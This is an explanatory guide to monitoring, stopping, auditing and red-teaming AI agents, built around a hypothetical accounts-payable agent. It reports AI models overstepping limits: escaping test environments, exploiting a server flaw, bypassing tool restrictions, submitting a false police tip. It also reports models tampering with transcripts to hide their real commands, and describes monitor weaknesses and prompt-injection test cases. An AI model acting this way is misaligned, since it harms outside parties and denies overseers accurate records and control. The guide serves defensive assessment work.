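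A fourth incident occurred in January. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the first search covered about 141,000 transcripts but missed a set that also had internet access. Staff found that set in August while gathering transcripts for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts. A first pass picked out 9.2 million (1.9%) with signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The search found no other case as severe.

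Anthropic says that before July it monitored some high-risk evaluations in real time, but generally ran automated reviews on only a sample of transcripts afterwards. It has since added a classifier that looks for attempts to escape a test environment and for unexpected internet access. If the classifier detects either, it blocks the tool call, ends the task and alerts a person.

On 9 October, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) reported a milder group of cases on real websites, some run by US government agencies. Claude had used a software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted sensitive forms, reached restricted data, and got around limits on its own web-reading tool. Anthropic considered the real-world impact minimal. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia crime website*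 (2026), Anthropic attributed most of the cases to "persistence", in which Claude works around a restriction instead of stopping.

In the case that drew the most attention, Claude Haiku 4.5 was making up and carrying out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. On 18 July it submitted a false tip about an unsolved murder to a Philadelphia police website. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic under fire as AI model submits false homicide tip* reports that Anthropic discovered the tip on 28 September, 72 days later, and told the police on 7 October, nine days after that. The police called the delay "unacceptable".

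The website's spam filter had marked the tip as spam, so it never reached investigators. The filter prevented more harm than anything on Anthropic's side. The police also had the tip in their records but didn't know about it until Anthropic told them.

The classifier Anthropic described in August might well have missed this tip. It checks for escapes and unexpected internet access, but this test was meant to use the web, where filling in forms is ordinary. A monitor would have needed a rule about submitting forms to real organisations.

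Anthropic ended the testing process that had produced the tip, added a validation step for future tests, and said it was changing its training to make such behaviour less likely. By mid-November, it had also paused many evaluations that give models internet access and added real-time monitoring to web-search tests that still needed a connection, according to Ryan in *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading*, a report on Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026).

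Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, assessed Anthropic's August report for METR. They worked only from the internal version of that report, so they did not test the monitoring themselves. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, thezvi says they questioned the methodology but affirmed that the risk is low. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review, but it appeared without redactions, and Anthropic's feedback led only to minor changes that did not affect the conclusions.

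### Limiting the loss before anyone reacts

A spending cap limits the loss even if the response is slow, but it has to apply to the right payments. The company pays out €600,000 on an ordinary day, so a cap on all payments would have to be higher than that, and the thief could take the whole €300,000 without reaching it. Under the cap suggested earlier, €5,000 a day on payments to recently changed accounts, the payment system would send two payments of €2,000 to the thief and refuse the third. The company would lose €4,000 that day, whether someone responded in three minutes or three hours.

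An automatic stop can also act faster than a person. For example, the payment system could suspend the agent at the third payment within an hour to accounts changed in the past day. In the fraud, that payment comes less than two and a half minutes after the first. If three suppliers change banks on a typical day and each sends one invoice a week, fewer than one payment a day would normally go to a recently changed account, so false alarms would be rare.

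Where this check runs affects how much the company loses. If the payment system checks before sending each payment, it holds the third and the company loses €4,000. If a separate program reads the log every five minutes, it may just miss the third payment, and seven payments (€14,000) could leave before the next check. An attacker could avoid this rule by waiting two days after changing the account numbers, so the company still needs the cap, which covers accounts changed in the past month.

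A holding period gives people time to respond. If the payment system holds every payment for four hours, a response that takes three hours can prevent the whole loss, as long as the stop also cancels pending payments. Suppliers get their money four hours later, which few would notice.

These measures work because the loss builds up over many payments or takes time to become final. An alert could not have stopped PocketOS's nine-second deletion, and nobody can take back confidential prices once a competitor has them. The company has to prevent actions like these through approval, isolation or policy.

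Automatic responses can also do damage. An attacker who learned the rule could trigger it on purpose and hold up the company's payments every morning. OpenAI advises limiting automated responses to containment measures with a well-defined scope that people have approved in advance, and leaving serious or ambiguous incidents to human judgement. Suspending only payments to recently changed accounts would fit that advice and let the agent keep paying everyone else while a clerk investigated.

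### Stopping the agent and everything it started

Typing "stop" into the agent's chat window is only an instruction, and a dependable stop has to work even if the model ignores it.

OpenAI's guide treats stopping a task and revoking its credentials as separate operations, because doing one doesn't accomplish the other. If the company shuts down the harness, a token that the agent has already passed to another service may still work. If the company revokes the token instead, the payment system may still send 40 payments it has already accepted, because that system uses its own credential at the bank.

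A full stop for the accounts-payable agent could follow this order:

1. The payment system refuses new requests from the agent and cancels payments it has not yet sent.
2. The service that issues credentials stops giving the agent new ones and revokes those it already has.
3. The harness ends the task, along with any other agents, scheduled jobs or background programs that the task started.
4. Someone checks the bank's records to confirm that no more payments are leaving.

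The payment system comes first because it handles the money most directly. The third step often fails because many companies run software that automatically restarts failed programs, so an agent that an engineer shuts down may be running again a few seconds later. Any agents it created may also keep running, especially if they have their own credentials.

On a hosted platform, the customer may be unable to end the agent's process itself and have to ask the platform's operator to do it. The customer can still carry out the first step in its own payment system, which is another reason to have a switch there.

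The stop should be as narrow as the situation allows. OpenAI recommends revoking the narrowest affected authority so that useful work can continue. People are probably also less reluctant to use a narrow stop. A clerk may hesitate to shut down the whole accounts department over one odd payment but be willing to suspend changes to bank details.

**Recovery.** After stopping the agent, the company has to repair the damage. It asks the bank to recall the stolen payments, restores the suppliers' old account numbers from a copy made before the forged email arrived, and checks the payment records against the bank's statement. It also has to move the forged email out of the mailbox and clear any notes the agent saved from it. Otherwise, the agent may read the same instructions when it restarts and change the account numbers again.

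OpenAI wants each agent's owner to write down in advance who responds, how to stop unsafe work, and the conditions for letting the agent resume. For this fraud, one condition should be that the agent can no longer save changes to bank details by itself.

### Stop drills

A stop drill tests monitoring, alerts and shutdown together by causing a harmless event and timing the response. OpenAI recommends holding drills before giving agents broad autonomy and suggests including a compromised tool and an attempt to send out sensitive data.

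The company first needs a time limit for stopping payments, which it can calculate from the loss it will accept. If it will accept losing €20,000 and the agent can pay out €100,000 an hour, the last payment has to leave within 12 minutes of the first bad one.

For the drill, the assessor runs a copy of the agent connected to a dummy bank, with alerts going to the people who would normally receive them. A few managers know about the drill, but the people on duty do not. At 10:00 the assessor has the agent start paying dummy suppliers whose account numbers have just changed. The results might be:

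| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 10:00 | The first bad payment leaves |
| 10:04 | The detection rule triggers an alert |
| 10:19 | Someone on duty opens the alert |
| 10:26 | That person suspends the agent |
| 10:31 | The last bad payment leaves |

The response time was 31 minutes. The company's report might give 26, leaving out the time the payment system went on sending payments it had already accepted. At €100,000 an hour, the loss would have been about €52,000, more than twice what the company can accept. The longest delay was the 15 minutes before anyone opened the alert.

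After the stop, the assessor should also count how many of the agent's credentials still work and how many of its subtasks are still running. Both numbers should be zero. It is also worth recording how long it takes to restore the correct account numbers and resume safe operation.

One successful drill during office hours doesn't prove much, because an attacker can choose a Friday evening. The company should repeat the drill outside office hours and when the usual person is on holiday, and compare the slowest result, rather than the average, with its target.

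### Checklist for monitoring and stopping

An assessor should run these tests with dummy payments, and agree beforehand on how to call off the drill if a real incident occurs.

| Gap | Sign of it | Test | Evidence that closes it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log without monitoring | People open the log only after a complaint | Make a suspicious dummy payment and tell nobody on duty | An alert within the agreed time |
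| Rules miss valid credentials | Alerts cover only failed logins and malicious software | Change a dummy supplier's account with the agent's own credential and no phone call | An alert that names the change |
| Silence unnoticed | No rule covers a missing log | Stop the test log for 15 minutes | An alert from a separate machine |
| Alert reaches nobody | A shared mailbox, or hundreds of unread alerts | Send a test alert outside office hours | A named person responds within the agreed time |
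| No authority to stop | Staff on duty have to ask a manager first | Ask the person on duty to pause the test agent | They do it alone, without looking for instructions |
| Response slower than the loss | Nobody has calculated the loss per hour | Time a drill from the first bad payment to the last | A loss below the agreed maximum, even in the slowest drill |
| Cap too broad to help | One limit covers all payments | Send dummy payments to recently changed accounts | The payment system refuses them once they reach the narrower cap |
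| Stop leaves credentials working | Stopping the agent is the only step in the plan | Try each of the agent's credentials after the stop | Every system refuses them |
| Subtasks continue | Automatic restarts, scheduled jobs or a payment queue | Stop the agent while it has payments waiting and another agent working for it | No further activity in the dummy bank's log or the other agent's |
| No safe restart | The plan ends when the agent stops | Restart the test agent with the forged email still in its mailbox | The agent cannot save the false account number, and a named person has approved the restart |

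## Reviewing code and configuration, and how common the gaps are

An assessor can find a payment limit that is ten times too high, and many of the gaps in the earlier checklists, by reading the company's existing policies, architecture diagrams, code, live settings, credentials and records of past actions. Most of the work is comparing these sources and noting where they disagree. Reading them poses little risk to the running system, so it makes sense to do it before any live test.

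### Following one rule through the system

For example, the finance policy requires a clerk's approval once payments to one account exceed €2,000 in a month. The architecture diagram shows every payment passing through a policy service. The service's code adds up the past 30 days' payments correctly and compares the total with a limit it reads from a settings file. On the live system that limit is €20,000, because an engineer raised it for a trial and forgot to change it back. The list of credentials includes a second token that can create payments. It belongs to a nightly job that isn't on the diagram. In March's records, 31 payments needed a clerk's approval and had none. The wrong limit let 22 of them through, and the nightly job made the other nine.

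The company has two gaps, and correcting the limit would not fix the nightly job. An assessor who read only the policy, the diagram and the code would have missed both gaps.

Some mismatches between the policy and the live system are harmless. If the live limit were €1,500, the system would be stricter than the policy, and the company would only have to decide which limit it wanted.

Anthropic had a gap of this kind in the classifiers that are meant to stop its models from helping anyone build a biological weapon. It first released models with these safeguards in May 2025, but according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the classifiers did not run on contractors' chats until April 2026. A reviewer who read only the description of the safeguard would have had no reason to suspect this. Listing every route to the model and checking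 the live setting on each one would probably have exposed it.

| Source | What it can show | What it can't show |
|---|---|---|
| Policy documents | What the company requires, and since when | Whether any system applies the rule |
| Architecture diagram | Where the designers meant each control to act | Routes added later or left out |
| Code | How a check works, and what happens when it fails | Whether this version is running, and with which settings |
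| Live settings | Which controls are on at this moment | Whether they were on last month |
| Credentials | Everything a holder could do | Whether anyone has done it |
| Past actions | What happened in the cases on record | Unrecorded actions, and attacks nobody has tried yet |

The assessor should export settings from the live system because the copy stored with the code may be out of date. Comparing hashes can confirm that the code under review matches the running version. The assessor should also query the target system for each token's permissions, because a token's intended purpose doesn't reliably show what it permits, as was the case at PocketOS.

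Nian and colleagues give the example of an agent that emails customers. A review before deployment might find that the email tool keeps no structured log, or that the code has nowhere to attach an approval step to a query for customer records. If the code has no approval step at all, the assessor can record that control as absent without running anything. A missing log or approval step doesn't prove that the agent will break a rule.

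### Sampling past actions

The accounts-payable agent makes about 8,000 payments in a month of 20 working days. If the records contain the necessary fields, a program can check every payment against the payment rule, so there is no reason to sample. People still have to settle questions a program can't, such as whether the invoice a clerk approved was genuine.

If the assessor checks 60 payments at random and finds nothing wrong, the month could still plausibly contain 400 faulty payments. That is 5% of the total, and at that rate a sample of 60 would miss every faulty payment about 5% of the time. To rule out a fault rate above 1%, or 80 payments, with the same confidence, the assessor would need a clean sample of about 300.

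It is usually better to add a second sample of payments where trouble is likely, such as first payments to a changed account or payments just under a limit. The assessor should personally choose both samples from the bank's statement, since the agent's log may be incomplete.

Missing and false entries can seriously mislead an assessor who relies on the record. In July 2026, OpenAI models escaped from a test environment and broke into the live systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The research groups METR and Redwood Research later examined about 1,300 transcripts of the models' activity. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) reports that an estimated 10% of the activity was missing from the transcripts. In roughly 7% of the transcripts reviewed, the models had used tricks that made the recorded commands and results differ from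 the real ones.

### What access an outside assessor needs

An outside assessor can compare only the sources that the company provides. In early 2026, METR examined Anthropic's safeguards with two very different levels of access.

The earlier review covered Anthropic's February report on the risk that its model Claude Opus 4.6 might sabotage the company's work. METR (2026) received five passages that Anthropic had removed from the public version, a draft of an internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions. A reviewer can use this material to test an argument for errors and omissions, but not to check whether a particular setting is on.

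In March, one METR employee spent three weeks at Anthropic testing part of the system that monitors the company's internal agents. Changing one environment variable made the system misclassify an agent's traffic, which made monitoring much less likely to cover it. METR called the flaw "highly non-obvious" to anyone without specific knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure.

Charnock and colleagues, most of whom work at the research organisation GovAI, call the second arrangement an embedded assessment. The evaluators get access similar to that of employees who do the same kind of work, usually in the company's own offices. The chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI have both committed to hosting such assessments. The paper divides the necessary access into three kinds:

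- *Infrastructure* means the systems themselves, such as sandboxes, monitors and code. Evaluators can see how the parts fit together, but the company exposes valuable secrets, and tests can disrupt real work.
- *Personnel* means interviews, demonstrations and meetings. Staff often know things that nobody has written down, although they may be more guarded with an outsider in the room.
- *Documentation* means incident reports, agent logs, internal assessments and the like. These help evaluators decide where to look. They can also take lawyers a long time to prepare, and a court may later order their disclosure.

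The paper recommends granting requests for further information by default and giving a specific reason for any refusal. A refusal is then useful evidence, because the assessor can list the controls it left unproven. The paper's authors know of nobody who has tried an embedded assessment of agents' security controls and permissions, as opposed to monitoring.

The company with the accounts-payable agent needs nothing so elaborate. Its assessor could ask for:

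- read-only access to the code and the live settings
- a list of every credential the agent can reach, with its permissions (the assessor has no need to see the secret keys themselves)
- the record of who approved each increase in the agent's permissions
- the rule for deciding which programs run in a sandbox, and a list of exceptions
- reports of past incidents and near misses
- an hour each with a clerk who approves payments and an engineer who maintains the agent

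The engineer could probably explain the €20,000 limit in a minute, while an assessor with only the documents would have to guess. The clerk may know that everyone uses the nightly job for urgent invoices.

A scheduled review gives the company time to tidy up beforehand. Charnock and colleagues point out that nuclear and food inspectors make unannounced visits for this reason. An easier precaution is to export the settings on the day somebody proposes the review and again when it starts, then ask about every difference.

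The assessor's own access should also be limited. Attackers would value an account that can read the whole payment system, so it should expire when the review ends, and the company should log its use. Charnock and colleagues also suggest that evaluators work on company-managed devices.

### Tracing a statement about Anthropic's sandboxes

Charnock and colleagues also report that only some of Anthropic's internal agents run in sandboxes, citing the February report on Claude Opus 4.6. Claims like this tend to get broader as people repeat them, so the original report is worth checking.

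In a report ten months ago, Anthropic wrote of autonomous coding agents that "some but not all of these code agents are run within sandboxed environments." The report gives no percentage and does not list the exceptions. Anthropic also wrote that employees occasionally run small prototypes from their own development environments without further supervision, usually with restricted tools, and that the safeguards for the most common autonomous agents were "evolving rapidly".

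So the claim is accurate, but it doesn't support a figure for Anthropic's agents as a whole or a conclusion about December 2026. It also doesn't establish a control gap by itself. The exceptions would be a gap if Anthropic's own rules required a sandbox for all of these agents, or for the kind of work the exceptions do. An embedded evaluator would ask for the rule and the list of exceptions.

The missing sandboxes are more concerning given the other controls in the report. When employees use Claude Code interactively, commands outside their allowed list usually wait for review. Anthropic considered this review weak even against simple attempts to make a command look relevant, and most users automatically approved code changes.

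The report also describes automated monitoring as covering "a large majority" of internal Claude Code use, but elsewhere describes a supervising model that runs on at least 10% of code edits and commands, for more than 90% of employees. These descriptions can both be true, apparently because the supervisor also reads the earlier actions in the same session each time it runs. If it ran on one action in ten, chosen at random, it would cover about 71% of the actions in a 30-action session on average, but would have only a 10% chance of covering the last one. A reader who relied on the first description would therefore be far too confident about catching an agent whose final command deletes a database.

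### Scanning code automatically

Reading code by hand is slow, but a static scanner can do part of the job by searching code for risky patterns without running it. *Agent Audit* (Zhang, Nian and Zhao, 2026) describes an open-source scanner designed for agents that checked 22,009 lines of Python in 0.87 seconds, so a company could run it after every change.

Suppose one of the accounts-payable agent's tools takes a supplier's name from the model and pastes it into a database query. An attacker could write a name that changes what the query does. Agent Audit marks the name as untrusted because it enters the tool from outside. It follows the name through the function, looks for anything that would make it safe, and checks whether it reaches a dangerous operation such as a query or a shell command. Other parts of the scanner search for passwords and keys, and check configuration files for problems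 such as missing authentication or access to too many folders.

Each finding gets a confidence score between 0 and 1. A problem inside a tool starts at 0.90, and one in an ordinary function starts at 0.55. If the scanner detects a safety check, it multiplies the score by 0.20. Findings at 0.92 or above go in the top tier, and the scanner hides those below 0.30 as probable false alarms.

These scores can hide real problems. Agent Audit recognises Python's `isinstance()` as a safety check, and developers often use it to confirm that a value is text. Based on the published figures, adding it to the supplier tool would reduce the score from 0.90 to 0.18, and the finding would no longer be shown. But a malicious name is also text, so the query would be no safer.

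Agent Audit found 40 of the 42 known vulnerabilities in a test on 22 samples and raised six false alarms. Semgrep, a general-purpose scanner, found ten. The same team built Agent Audit and the test set, which probably inflated the result, and the set included only kinds of problems the team had thought of. Agent Audit works mainly on Python and doesn't follow data from one function to another, so it could miss the problem if the supplier tool passed the name to a second function that built the query.

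General scanners also lack the company's finance policy, so they can't detect that a limit of €20,000 should be €2,000, or that a clerk's screen should include the account number. A clean scan therefore covers only a small part of the review.

### The 617 findings

Nian and colleagues, who include all three of Agent Audit's authors, scanned six well-known open-source agent projects: OpenHands, Generative Agents, SWE-agent, Gorilla, MLAgentBench and CodeAct. The scan produced 617 findings. The scanner rated 269 (44%) as critical and placed 134 (22%) in its highest confidence tier. About 64% of the findings concerned misuse of tools, mostly functions that accept input from the model without checking it.

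Severity measures how bad a problem would be if it were real, and confidence is the scanner's estimate of how likely it is to be real. The paper doesn't report how many findings are both critical and in the top confidence tier, so that number could be anywhere from 0 to 134, and the 269 should not be read as a count of critical vulnerabilities.

Several of the six projects are research code. Generative Agents simulates characters who talk to each other, and MLAgentBench tests how well agents do machine-learning research. Unchecked input in a simulation on a researcher's laptop matters much less than the same flaw in a program that pays invoices. The six projects were also hand-picked, so we can't use them to estimate what share of deployed agents have such flaws.

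Nian and colleagues call the scan a "lower bound" on the problem, which it would be if every finding were real, but nobody reports having confirmed the findings. They acknowledge that the scan measures security, not whether a system keeps good audit records. They infer poor records from poor security, which is reasonable because a project that doesn't check its inputs may well have neglected its logs, but the scan did not test this connection.

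A separate experiment shows that a tool's findings may not lead to any confirmed vulnerabilities. Lv, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *AgentLens*, compared three tools on Langflow, software for building agents, and counted only problems they could trigger in a running copy. Agent Audit's findings yielded none, AgentFuzz, an existing testing tool, found three, and their own tool, AgentLens, found 11. The comparison favours AgentLens because Agent Audit never tries to trigger anything. Still, a weakness may not be exploitable, either because no input an attacker controls can reach it or because another control blocks it.

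AgentLens also starts with a static review. It maps how an agent's parts connect, marks the weaknesses and defences, and looks for paths from outside input to a dangerous operation. Then it tries each path. It tried 70 paths across five popular coding agents and confirmed 44 vulnerabilities, so more than a third of the paths selected by the static review did not produce a confirmed vulnerability.

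At 15 minutes each, sorting 617 findings by hand would take 154 hours, or nearly four working weeks, while sorting only the 134 in the top tier would take less than a week. For each finding, the assessor should ask whether an outsider's text can reach the code, what credential the code holds, and which other control would stop the action. A flaw in the accounts-payable agent's email reader should get attention before an identical one in a script that only an administrator can start. Findings that can't be triggered today may still be worth fixing if the repair is easy, because a tool added later might make them reachable.

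### The study of 70 agent projects

*Architectural Design Decisions in AI Agent Harnesses* (Wei, 2026) provides the broadest count of controls. It covers 70 publicly available agent projects, from small teaching tools to large industrial systems, on a list fixed on 23 March 2026. The source code was open for 67 of them, and Wei used other public material for the other three. AI agents helped find the relevant code, and people made the final judgements. In a check of 15 projects, reviewers initially agreed on 94% of the entries.

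| Isolation | Share | Audit records | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 17% | None | 40% |
| Separate process | 45% | Basic logs | 35% |
| Container | 31% | Structured records | 20% |
| WebAssembly | 7% | Tamper-evident records | 5% |

On these figures, 62% of the projects had no isolation stronger than a separate process, which may have all the rights of the user who started it. Three-quarters had basic logs at best. An organisation that picks a public project and adds nothing to it should expect weak logs, and quite possibly weak isolation.

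The study also covers approval, which ranges from none through one-off confirmation to formal policies. It doesn't report how common each is, so we can't use it to estimate how often approval is missing.

The percentages are shares of projects rather than of running systems, so a project with a million users counts the same as one with ten. They also appear to record what a project supports, which may differ from what is on by default. For example, OpenClaw, which is in the sample, can run commands in containers, but its default installation doesn't. No category covers virtual machines or processes that the operating system restricts, so some fairly strong sandboxes may be in the "separate process" row.

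The table's percentages contain small arithmetic errors, since no whole number of projects out of 70 rounds to 45%, 35% or 5%. For example, 31 projects would be 44% and 32 would be 46%. Each percentage is off by about one project, so the table is good enough for a rough picture.

Wei's figures for how often two features occur together have more serious problems. The paper defines *support* as the share of projects that have both features, and gives 0.89 for container isolation combined with structured safety policies. Only 31% of the projects use containers, so the support can't be higher than 0.31. Even if "isolation" meant any kind at all, the limit would be 0.83. The paper likewise gives a support of 0.62 for building tools mainly around MCP and having better tool discovery, although only 14% of projects are in the MCP group.

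The paper also gives a *lift* of 3.4 for containers and safety policies. Lift compares how often two features occur together with how often they would if they were unrelated:

lift = P(both) ÷ (P(container) × P(policy))

Wei states that all the container projects and 23% of the others have a policy engine. The overall share with a policy engine is then 0.31 × 1 + 0.69 × 0.23 ≈ 0.47, and the lift is 0.31 ÷ (0.31 × 0.47) ≈ 2.1. Because 31% of projects use containers, the lift cannot exceed about 3.2.

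A lift of 2.1 would still mean that projects with containers are much more likely to have a policy engine, which is plausible because developers who care about one control may well care about another. But Wei keeps the full data internal, so outsiders can't tell whether the mistake is in the summary figures or in the shares behind them. It seems reasonable to use the single-feature table with caution and leave the co-occurrence figures out of any argument.

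### Surveys of products and companies

*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026) examines products rather than code. It documents 30 widely used agents in depth, under six headings that include autonomy and control, evaluation, and safety. This helps buyers compare products, but the index can't show how customers have configured them. For example, one company may run an agent in a sandbox with a narrow token, while another gives the same agent an administrator's password.

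Companies that sell security or management tools, such as Gravitee and Cyera, also survey businesses about their AI agents. These surveys are weak evidence of how common the gaps are, because the sellers benefit from alarming results and the respondents may be unusually worried about security or have recently had an incident.

Even in an honest survey with a good sample, the questions are a problem. A "yes" to "Do you monitor your agents?" could mean that someone looks at the logs once a week or that a system stops the agents automatically. A company that never looks for incidents can truthfully answer that it knows of none, so the companies with the worst monitoring may report the fewest incidents. Managers also can't count agents they don't know about. A survey can still measure what managers know and worry about, and perhaps how that changes if the seller asks a similar group the same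 question each year. Before quoting a figure, an assessor should find out who answered, how the seller recruited them, and the exact wording of the question.

None of this evidence shows what share of deployed agents lack an approval gate, a working sandbox or an enforced policy. A company can get a much better figure for its own agents. For example, a company with 12 agents that each need all four controls has 48 controls to check. Its review might find that six are absent, nine are partial, five are ineffective and ten have good evidence behind them. The remaining 18 look right in the review but haven't been shown to work, so they need a live test.

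## Red-team tests of a running system

Reviewing code and settings can confirm that a payment limit has the right value, but only a live test can show that the payment system refuses a payment above it.

Red teaming is authorised testing that imitates an attacker or provokes a failure to see whether controls work. Security firms also sell penetration tests, which look for ways to break into a system. The two overlap for an AI agent, because an attacker can break in by sending an email that manipulates the model.

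### Permission, limits and a separate copy

Before anyone tests the accounts-payable agent, the owner of each system involved has to agree in writing. The head of accounts payable can authorise a test of the agent, but not of the bank or the platform that hosts it. Testing either without permission may be a crime. The agreement should list the systems and accounts the testers may use, the dates, the actions they must not take, and somebody they can call at any hour. It should also give the conditions that end the test, such as a dummy payment appearing at the real bank.

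If the testers use AI agents themselves, the document has to limit those agents too. *AI raises new questions about what penetration testing proves* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports on research by CREST, a non-profit body that accredits security testers. Of the firms that offer "threat-led" tests, which imitate real attackers' methods, 81% use AI beyond experimentation, though with limited autonomy.

The test should run on a pre-production copy, with a dummy bank and dummy suppliers. The copy must be isolated from real systems, and some of the best-resourced companies have got this wrong. *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, a TechRadar opinion piece by a security vendor's co-founder, counts roughly 30 cases, disclosed by four AI companies between July and October 2026, in which agents took unauthorised actions during training or evaluation. About half of the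 cases reached an outside party. In Anthropic's case, a misunderstanding with an evaluation partner left test machines connected to the internet, although the models had been told they were in an offline simulation. Before doing anything else, a tester should therefore try to reach the real bank's address from the copy and confirm that the connection fails.

In October, three US agencies published ten voluntary practices for companies that train or evaluate highly capable agents. According to National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*, the practices include assessing risks before a run, starting only when leadership is satisfied, discarding infrastructure after one use, and sending all traffic through a monitored gateway with a strict list of permitted destinations. Testers also need a fast way to stop the agent. After stopping it, they should confirm that it is contained before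 it resumes work, a step that ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* also lists.

These practices define a "control incident" as one in which the agent does something nobody instructed it to do. This excludes an agent that obeys a malicious email, because the email counts as an instruction. A company that uses the agencies' definition in its own test plan should add this case, since it is the one most likely to cost an accounts department money.

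### One test from start to finish

Suppose the company has repaired its worst gap and now says that the agent can't change a supplier's bank details by itself. The tester turns this into a hypothesis that one observation could disprove:

> The account number in a supplier's record stays the same until a clerk has approved the new one.

It helps to test one control at a time. If the company's spam filter deletes the tester's email before the agent reads it, the account number will stay the same, but the tester won't learn whether the approval gate works. The tester can switch the filter off in the copy, then repeat the test later with every control on.

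The tester creates a dummy supplier with an invented account number and chooses a second invented number as the marker. The marker belongs to nobody and appears nowhere else, so any system that contains it must have received it from the test. The tester reads the supplier's record directly from the database and saves a copy.

Next, a clerk approves a third number, and the tester confirms that the record changes as it should. Without this step, the tester could mistake a broken database connection for a working control.

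The tester then emails the test mailbox, giving the marker as the supplier's new account number, and the agent processes the email as it would any other. Whatever the agent replies, the tester checks the database, because the agent may say it has "updated the details" when it hasn't, or refuse the request even though the record has changed. The tester also submits a realistic invoice from the dummy supplier and checks which account at the dummy bank receives the money, in case the payment system reads the account number from somewhere else.

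OpenAI distinguishes an attempted action from a completed effect, and recommends keeping enough evidence to show both. The tester searches the logs for the marker. The logs should contain the request, the refusal and the rule that caused it. If the company has promised an alert, the tester notes who received it and when. The tester still reports a refusal that leaves no record as a finding, because an attacker could keep trying without anyone noticing.

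Finally, the tester removes the dummy supplier and the emails, clears anything the agent has saved to memory, revokes the testers' credentials and switches the spam filter back on. Comparing the settings with an export from before the test will catch anything the tester forgot. The log entries should stay, labeled as a test. If the copy is disposable, the tester can save the evidence and delete the rest.

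### Why testers also call the tool directly

Suppose the agent reads the email, replies that it can't accept bank details by email, and makes no tool call. The record hasn't changed, but the tester still doesn't know whether the approval gate exists, because there was no call for it to stop. The model might still output the call after a differently worded email or an update.

So the tester also sends the request without the model, and compares the results:

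| Through the model | Direct call | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| The model makes no call | The database refuses | The control works, and this email did not manipulate the model |
| The model makes no call | The database accepts | The control is missing, and only the model's judgement prevented the change |
| The model makes the call | The database refuses | The control works, although the email manipulated the model |
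| The model makes the call | The database accepts | The control is missing, and an outsider has a way to exploit that |

A tester who used only the model would see the same thing in the first two rows and might pass both systems.

The tester has to make the direct call with the agent's own credential, from the machine where the agent runs. If the tester used a personal account, the database might refuse the call because that account has no rights, and the refusal wouldn't show whether the agent has them.

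The tester can also give the call to the harness as if the model had just output it, which tests any rule in the harness, or send it straight to the supplier database, which tests the database's own rule. If the harness rejects the call and the database accepts it, the company is relying on the harness being the only way into the database, and the tester should look for other ways in.

Testing through the model is still worthwhile. It shows whether a stranger's text can lead to a harmful call, and it may reveal that the agent combines tools in a way the tester hadn't thought of. It also includes the people around the agent, such as the clerk who sees the resulting request.

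### Choosing what to test

OpenAI's guide lists eight classes of attack or failure, with something to validate for each. The last column applies them to the accounts-payable agent.

| Class | What to validate | Possible test |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | Untrusted text cannot authorise a sensitive action | Put a new account number in an otherwise genuine invoice |
| Tool misuse and excessive agency | Actions stay within the task, including in combination | Let a dummy subscription lapse, and see whether the agent can pay to renew it |
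| Identity and delegation abuse | Authentication, scope, delegation, replay protection and revocation work | Send one authorised payment request twice |
| Supply-chain compromise | Somebody reviews new capabilities and updates | Add a harmless write action to a test connector, and see whether the agent can use it before its owner has approved it |
| Context and memory poisoning | Saved context is isolated and cannot silently redirect sensitive actions | Give the agent a false fact in one supplier's email, then process another supplier's invoice the next day |
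| Disclosure of sensitive data | Limits on data access and outside actions hold | Plant a dummy price in one supplier's record, and request it as another supplier |
| Runaway or cascading execution | Enforced limits apply to execution and delegation | Submit an invoice that the agent can never complete, and count its tool calls |
| Tampering with controls or records | Controls keep working, and each action is attributable | Make the logging service unavailable, and see whether payments wait |

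OpenAI calls the list illustrative, and it omits some of the gaps that matter most here, such as a clerk who approves everything or a limit that someone entered incorrectly. The tester should add tests based on the company's own inventory, starting with the actions that could have the largest effect if completed.

In the guide's example of a coding agent, the system passes the red-team test even though the agent follows harmful instructions. A developer asks the agent to fix a bug, and a file in the project contains instructions to install an unapproved software package and disable a security test. The agent may waste time or propose a harmful change. But the project's rules block the package, and the agent has no permission to merge its own work, so nothing harmful reaches production.

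A company that wants a fuller method can use the GenAI Red Teaming Manual, which OWASP's *AI Red Teaming & Evaluation* page lists alongside criteria for choosing a testing supplier. NeuralTrust (2026), a security vendor that contributed to the manual, describes eight phases, which include planning, mapping the system, attacking it, measuring the impact, reporting and repair. One phase tests whether an attack can outlast a session by corrupting the agent's memory or tools, a check that is easy to omit from a test that lasts an afternoon. The manual was still open for public comment in July.

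Companies that hire testers can also ask for a credential. In August, Professional Security's *NCSC, comments on agentic AI* reported that CREST had launched an accreditation for firms that test systems built on language models. The accreditation is too new to have much of a track record, but ordinary experience in security testing may not be enough, judging by *Summary Analysis of Responses to the Request for Information* (Riggs, Hamin and colleagues, 2026). It found wide agreement among people who wrote to the US government about agent security that established practices still apply but need adapting.

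### IBM's test of a GitHub assistant

Eykholt and colleagues, the IBM researchers who later reviewed OpenClaw's design, ran two penetration tests on unnamed commercial agent products in 2025. They wanted to know whether companies with strict coding standards and formal reviews produce safer agents than open-source projects do.

The first product helped developers fix bugs on GitHub, where programmers store code and discuss problems with it in posts called issues. When a developer put a special tag on an issue, the product sent the text, all the comments and a copy of the code to one or more agents, which looked for the cause and proposed a fix. A separate judging step picked the best proposal and posted it as a comment. If the developer had also enabled editing, other agents wrote the code change, which a person could review and approve.

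The testers assumed two kinds of attacker. A "contributor" could read the code and open issues but not change anything, and had to wait for somebody with more rights, who might be acting in good faith, to apply the tag. An "owner" could also change the code in one project, and might try to use the assistant to reach other people's projects or the servers it ran on. Both attackers saw only what the assistant published.

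The testers received the application's code and a diagram of its infrastructure, and tested an instance in an isolated pre-production environment. They thought the code and diagram only saved them time, since a determined attacker could have worked out much the same information from outside.

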